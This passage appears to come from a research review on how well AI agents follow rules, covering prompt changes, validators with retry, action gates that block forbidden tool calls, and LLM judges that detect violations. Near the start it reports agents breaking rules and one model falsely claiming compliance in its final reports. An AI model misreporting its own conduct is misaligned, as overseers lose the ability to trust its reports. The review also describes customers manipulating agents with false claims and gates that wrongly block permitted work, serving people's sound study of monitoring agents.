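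In half of the pairs where only the agent under pressure broke the rule, it did so without having received an automated message, so the opening instructions were enough to cause the violation. Lee and colleagues also tested messages that contained only a label identifying them as automated. These had no significant effect in 23 of 24 comparisons, which suggests that the instruction to continue, rather than the interruption, caused the extra violations.

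Developers can't rely on the agent to report its own violations. In 12 of 20 sampled violations, Gemma 4 26B wrote in its final report that it had complied.

### Prompt changes with a matched baseline

Researchers have now tested several ways of strengthening prompts against matched baselines, which keep the task and model the same and change only the part of the prompt under test.

| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Result |
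|---|---|---|
| State the rules | The same requests without them | All-rule rate rose from about 10% to 62–83% |
| Put a rule in the user's request | The same rule in a document | Violations fell from 32.2% to 4.7% |
| Ask for a plan first | The same output budget, no plan | No gain |
| End with a reminder | The same rules, no reminder | Average gain of 1.7 to 5.8 points |
| Reorganise the instructions | The same information in its original form | Small, mixed changes |
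| Repeat instructions during a task | The same videos, no repetition | Larger gains in four of five models |

The last two rows come from *Omni-Life* (2026), which tested assistants that watched a video and had to speak at the right moments. Its reminders also gave the models more chances to respond, so repeating the instruction may not explain the whole gain. In simulated conversations, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that restating a full persona worked slightly better than a short reminder to stay in character, but this finding is tentative.

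The largest gains came from stating a rule that the model would otherwise not see or would have to find in a document. In Lee and colleagues' test, the user's request also named the items that the rule covered, which may have helped as much as the rule's position. There is much weaker evidence that strengthening a rule helps once the prompt states it clearly. Firmer wording and emphasis appeared to help, but something else also changed in those comparisons.

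Some of the open models that Lee and colleagues tested are newer than GPT-5.5, but newer models did not always comply better. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, from August 2026, broke at least half of the document rules even without pressure to continue. The closest evidence for newer proprietary models is GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score in the word-count test described earlier, which relied on exact feedback. Newer models may well follow more than seven of Vasileva's rules. But even a model that followed each of 14 rules 95% of the time would follow all of them in slightly less than half of its answers if the failures were independent.

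## How much does checking rules outside the model raise compliance?

Models sometimes break a rule even when the prompt states it clearly. A program outside the model can block many of these violations, but blocking them doesn't complete the user's task. If the program blocks a forbidden refund, the agent still has to find a permitted way to help the customer. Tests of outside checks should report both how many violations get through and how many tasks the system completes.

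### Three ways to enforce a rule

In *constrained generation*, a program works out before each token which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. If a field may contain only "pending" or "shipped", the model can't write "delayed" there. This guarantees the enforced format as long as the model has room to finish, but the model can still write "shipped" for an order that is pending. Verma (2026) explains in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that constrained generation also can't enforce some format rules, such as requiring one field to state correctly how many items another field lists.

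A *validator with retry* checks the finished output. If the output fails, the program sends the model an error message and requests another version, repeating this until one passes or the attempts run out. A validator can test anything that code can calculate from the output, including whether two fields are consistent.

When an agent proposes a tool call, an *action gate* checks it against coded rules and current records. The tool runs only if the call passes.

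### A refund that breaks an airline's rules

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's agent to cancel an economy ticket and refund it, saying that he booked it by mistake this morning. He actually booked it five days ago, without insurance. Under the airline rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), the agent may cancel a trip that hasn't started only if at least one of these conditions holds:

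- The ticket is for business class.
- The passenger booked within the past 24 hours.
- The airline cancelled the flight.
- The passenger has insurance and is cancelling because of health or weather.

A gate would handle the request as follows:

1. The agent looks up the reservation and proposes a call to the cancellation tool.
2. The gate holds the call and reads the booking record.
3. It tests the four conditions and finds that none holds.
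4. It rejects the call, so the booking and the passenger's money stay where they are.
5. It tells the agent why, and the agent explains the decision to the passenger or proposes something the rules allow.

Constrained generation would allow this call, because it names a real tool and gives a correctly formed reservation number. The tool might accept it too. In the benchmark used in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), the airline's cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists but not whether the policy allows the cancellation. In 78% of the failures observed with a small model, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

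One of their test tasks resembles this example. A customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with a gate handled the task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without one did so in at most 1 of 16. The gate checks the booking record instead of relying on what the customer says.

### Format rules and retries

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used automated checks to collect usable data from a word-choice task. They gave eight open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) a word and a list of up to 16 others, and asked which two were most closely related to it. Across more than 12 million trials, a program checked that each answer contained exactly two words from the list. After a failure, they told the model its answer was invalid, restated the rules and allowed up to five more attempts.

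The table gives the percentage of answers that passed for some of the models. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | First answer | After retries | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 85.3% | 96.2% | 74% |
| phi-4 | 96.9% | 98.8% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0% | 96.3% | 82% |
| rnj-1 | 62.3% | 99.0% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8% | 86.8% | 27% |

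All of the eight models except Mistral 7B reached at least 96.3%. The program checked only the form of the answer, so two unrelated words from the list would pass.

Verma tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a harder format. To answer a question, a model had to list the relevant entities, gather facts about them and write the answer. At each step it had to return JSON, a structured text format, that met rules about lengths, allowed values and the form of identifiers. If an output failed, the model could try up to three more times, each time with the validator's error message added to the prompt.

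The validator accepted 75.7% of 2,896 first attempts. With retries, 948 of 973 runs (97.4%) completed all three steps. Much of the difference comes from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrapped all 475 of its first attempts in Markdown code block markers, so the validator rejected them all. Without Haiku, about 91% of first attempts passed, and the other eight models completed all but one of their runs.

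#### The error message or another try?

Neither experiment compared its retries with resampling, so the results don't show how much of any improvement came from the new text in the prompt and how much came from another attempt.

Haiku's results suggest that the new text helped. Its first attempts all failed in the same way, so resampling alone would almost certainly have failed too, yet 240 of its 475 second attempts passed. A plain reminder to leave out the Markdown marks might have worked equally well.

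The validator's messages were often incomplete. For a wrapped output, the validator reported only that the JSON was unreadable, but 350 of Haiku's 640 wrapped outputs also broke another rule, usually a length limit. All 24 runs that Haiku failed to complete ended with a length error. Verma suggests removing the wrapping marks with code before validation, so that the validator reports any remaining fault, but did not test this.

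Some failures can be fixed by changing the rule. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 28 failures, 18 exceeded length limits set slightly below the length it tended to write. When Verma checked the same outputs against higher limits, all 18 passed without a retry.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the feedback message on nine writing instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. When told which rule it had broken, the model satisfied all nine in fewer than five rounds. When told only that the output had failed, it satisfied six within 15 rounds. This suggests that specific messages help, though the test covered only nine instructions and lacked a resampling control.

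### Customer-service agents with a gate

Palumbo and colleagues tested a gate called FORGE on τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark. An agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change bookings or orders, and the benchmark mainly grades the final state of the database. They ran three models on all 50 airline tasks and all 114 retail tasks, four times each. The prompt contained the written policy both with and without the gate, so the difference in results measures the gate's effect beyond that of the prompt.

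| Tasks and model | Success without gate | Success with gate | All four runs succeed, without gate | All four runs succeed, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| Airline, average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail, average | 86.3% | 87.4% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

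On the airline tasks, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7% in the 33 combinations of task and model in which the gate blocked at least one call, and stayed at 84.8% in the other 117. This is good evidence that the gate caused the gain.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites a much larger effect for FORGE, with 52 of 90 trials succeeding without the gate and 88 of 90 with it. Those trials covered six selected tasks. The current version of the FORGE paper covers all 164 tasks in the benchmark, so its smaller gains are a better guide to the overall effect.

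Reddy and colleagues measured how much selecting tasks with many of the violations a check targets can inflate a result. Four simple gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success on all 50 airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points. On eight tasks selected this way, the gain in the same run was 30.0 points. A repeat of the full test with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, 12.3 points.

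The same four gates raised GPT-5.2's success from 61.2% to 71.6%. The 95% interval for that gain is wide, from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and includes the model's 14.5-point gain with FORGE.

Gates helped less in retail, where many of the benchmark's tools already refuse forbidden calls. In a small retail test by Reddy and colleagues, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug in a gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

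#### Counting violations directly

Task success is an imperfect measure of compliance, because an agent can break a rule and still leave the database in the right state. In 17 retail trials without the gate, Palumbo and colleagues found agents looking up products before the customer had logged in, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those trials received full marks.

Yu and colleagues tested an open model with 26 billion parameters on the same benchmark and counted violations directly, by checking every call that changed a record against a reference set of coded rules. The numbers of permitted calls are calculated from the published totals.

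| Tasks | Gate | Forbidden calls | Permitted calls | Share forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Off | 234 | 119 | 66.3% |
| Airline | On | 3 | 113 | 2.6% |
| Retail | Off | 188 | 423 | 30.8% |
| Retail | On | 40 | 542 | 6.9% |

The gate removed nearly all the forbidden airline calls, and the number of permitted calls stayed about the same. The share of airline calls that were forbidden without the gate depends on how strictly one reads the rule that customers must confirm each change. Under a looser reading, it was 36.8%.

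### Blocking an action and explaining why

FORGE and the gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* send the agent a reason when they block a call. Any improvement in the agent's success rate may come from preventing harmful changes, from showing the agent what to do next, or from both. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate these effects.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) did separate them. They ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench under three conditions. An LLM judge also looked for violations of the written policy, including rules that the gate did not cover.

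| Condition | Task success, all models | Task success, 27B model | Conversations the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 72.7% | 77.7% | 9.7% |
| Gate says only that the call did not run | 68.9% | 75.9% | 5.6% |
| Gate also names the broken rule and gives a hint | 70.9% | 71.2% | 6.5% |

Blocking without an explanation lowered success by 3.8 points. Adding an explanation recovered about half of that loss and helped four of the five models, but not the largest. Each task ran only once per condition, so the results for individual models are uncertain.

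Here the gate improved compliance without improving task success. With the gate, agents carried out no calls that its rules forbid. Without it, they made at least 33 forbidden changes in 28 conversations, so the gate had few harmful changes to prevent. It also stopped many other calls, and smaller models may be worse at finding another way to finish the task.

### Errors in the coded rules

A gate enforces the rules as coded, which may differ from the written policy. Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, uses a language model to turn a policy document into rules and then checks those rules for structural faults. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones.

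In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login, so no user could log in. Another rule required the user's confirmation for tools that only read data, such as the one that checks a flight's status.

A rule with a valid structure can still block legitimate work. To find such rules, Yu and colleagues tested each rule on recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. One early rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to. The test needs no new model calls, and developers can run it before they deploy a gate.

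Hand-written rules need checking too. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution. Their cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but their baggage gate was right only 2 of 42 times. Of the five gates they considered, only the cancellation gate's removal lowered the success rate.

How often a gate blocks permitted actions also depends on whether code or a language model makes the decision. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes ToolGuard, a gate that runs one coded check per rule and stops at the first failure. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), this kind of gate blocked at most 5.9% of the record-changing calls in ordinary conversations, while a gate in which a language model reads the policy and the conversation blocked 18.4% to 38.3%. The language-model gate also blocked more of the calls in conversations designed to cause violations (20.7% to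 57.5%) than the coded gate did (5.0% to 25.0%).

A gate has no effect on compliance with rules that are not coded into it. The τ²-bench policies require agents to make only one tool call at a time, but FORGE did not enforce this rule. Airline agents broke it in 34.5% of tool-using turns without the gate and 34.0% with it.

### Rules about meaning

Code often can't test a rule that depends on what somebody meant. The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking. FORGE approximates this by looking for a confirmation anywhere in the customer's earlier messages, so a "yes" about one reservation could also allow a change to another. Rules about empathy or tone are even harder to test with code, and developers usually use an LLM judge to check them.

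In *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on 318 simulated service conversations about healthcare, insurance and flights. They created violations in known places by giving the simulated agent altered instructions. For each of the agent's turns, the judge had to name the guideline that applied and say whether the agent had broken it. The table gives averages over the three subjects, calculated from the published results.

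| Judge | Violations detected | Compliant turns judged correctly | Whole conversations judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.6% | 90.6% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.0% | 83.7% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 92.1% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6% | 53.2% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7% | 47.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 87.9% | 88.3% | 45.5% |

The scores for whole conversations are low partly because each conversation has about 17 turns and one mistake fails it. The scoring is also stricter than a live check would need, because a judge gets no credit on a compliant turn if it names the wrong guideline. Naming the wrong guideline caused 57% of the GPT-5 errors on compliant turns that the researchers reviewed.

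The detection rates probably understate how well these judges would do on ordinary violations, because the researchers searched for alterations that a judge had missed. In the airline conversations, GPT-5 often accepted an action similar to the required one, such as continuing to help a customer the agent should have transferred to a person.

After training on 1,400 airline examples, Qwen3-8B detected about three times as many violations as before, including in healthcare and insurance, which the training had not covered.

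#### Combining code, judges and a logic solver

Many instructions mix rules that code can test with rules about meaning, such as "write 200 words in a positive tone". The system that Su and colleagues built handles these in three steps:

1. A language model lists the separate rules and how they combine, for example whether the output must satisfy all of them or only one.
2. For each rule that code can test, the model writes a short program. For each of the others, it writes a prompt for an LLM judge.
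3. A logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions holds, combines the results into one verdict.

The test used 820 pieces of writing, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 did not. Every method used GPT-4.1 as its language model.

| Method | Faulty outputs approved, of 429 | Good outputs rejected, of 391 |
|---|---|---|
| One LLM judge | 347 | 2 |
| Judge with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 |
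| Three judges that debate | 117 | 60 |
| Separate rules and solver, with a model checking every rule | 81 | 49 |
| Separate rules and solver, with code where possible | 23 | 18 |

The single judge approved 81% of the faulty outputs, while the full system approved 5%. The full system scored 94.8% on F1, which balances the two kinds of error, and the single judge scored 69.1%. Using code where possible cut wrong approvals from 81 to 23, mainly because GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting.

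All 23 remaining wrong approvals occurred because GPT-4.1 changed the text while passing it to the checking program, and the changed version satisfied the rules. A developer could prevent this by having ordinary code pass on the original text.

The benchmark has eight types of rule that code can test and only two about meaning (topic and tone), so it provides little evidence about subtler rules, such as whether an agent was empathetic. Judgements about meaning caused 12 of the 18 wrong rejections.

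The method needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, the method's F1 score was 37.3%, well below the 66.6% of a single judge using the same model. GPT-4o-mini put at least one rule in the wrong category in 508 of the 820 cases. For example, it wrote a program that searched for the word "education" to decide whether a text was about education.
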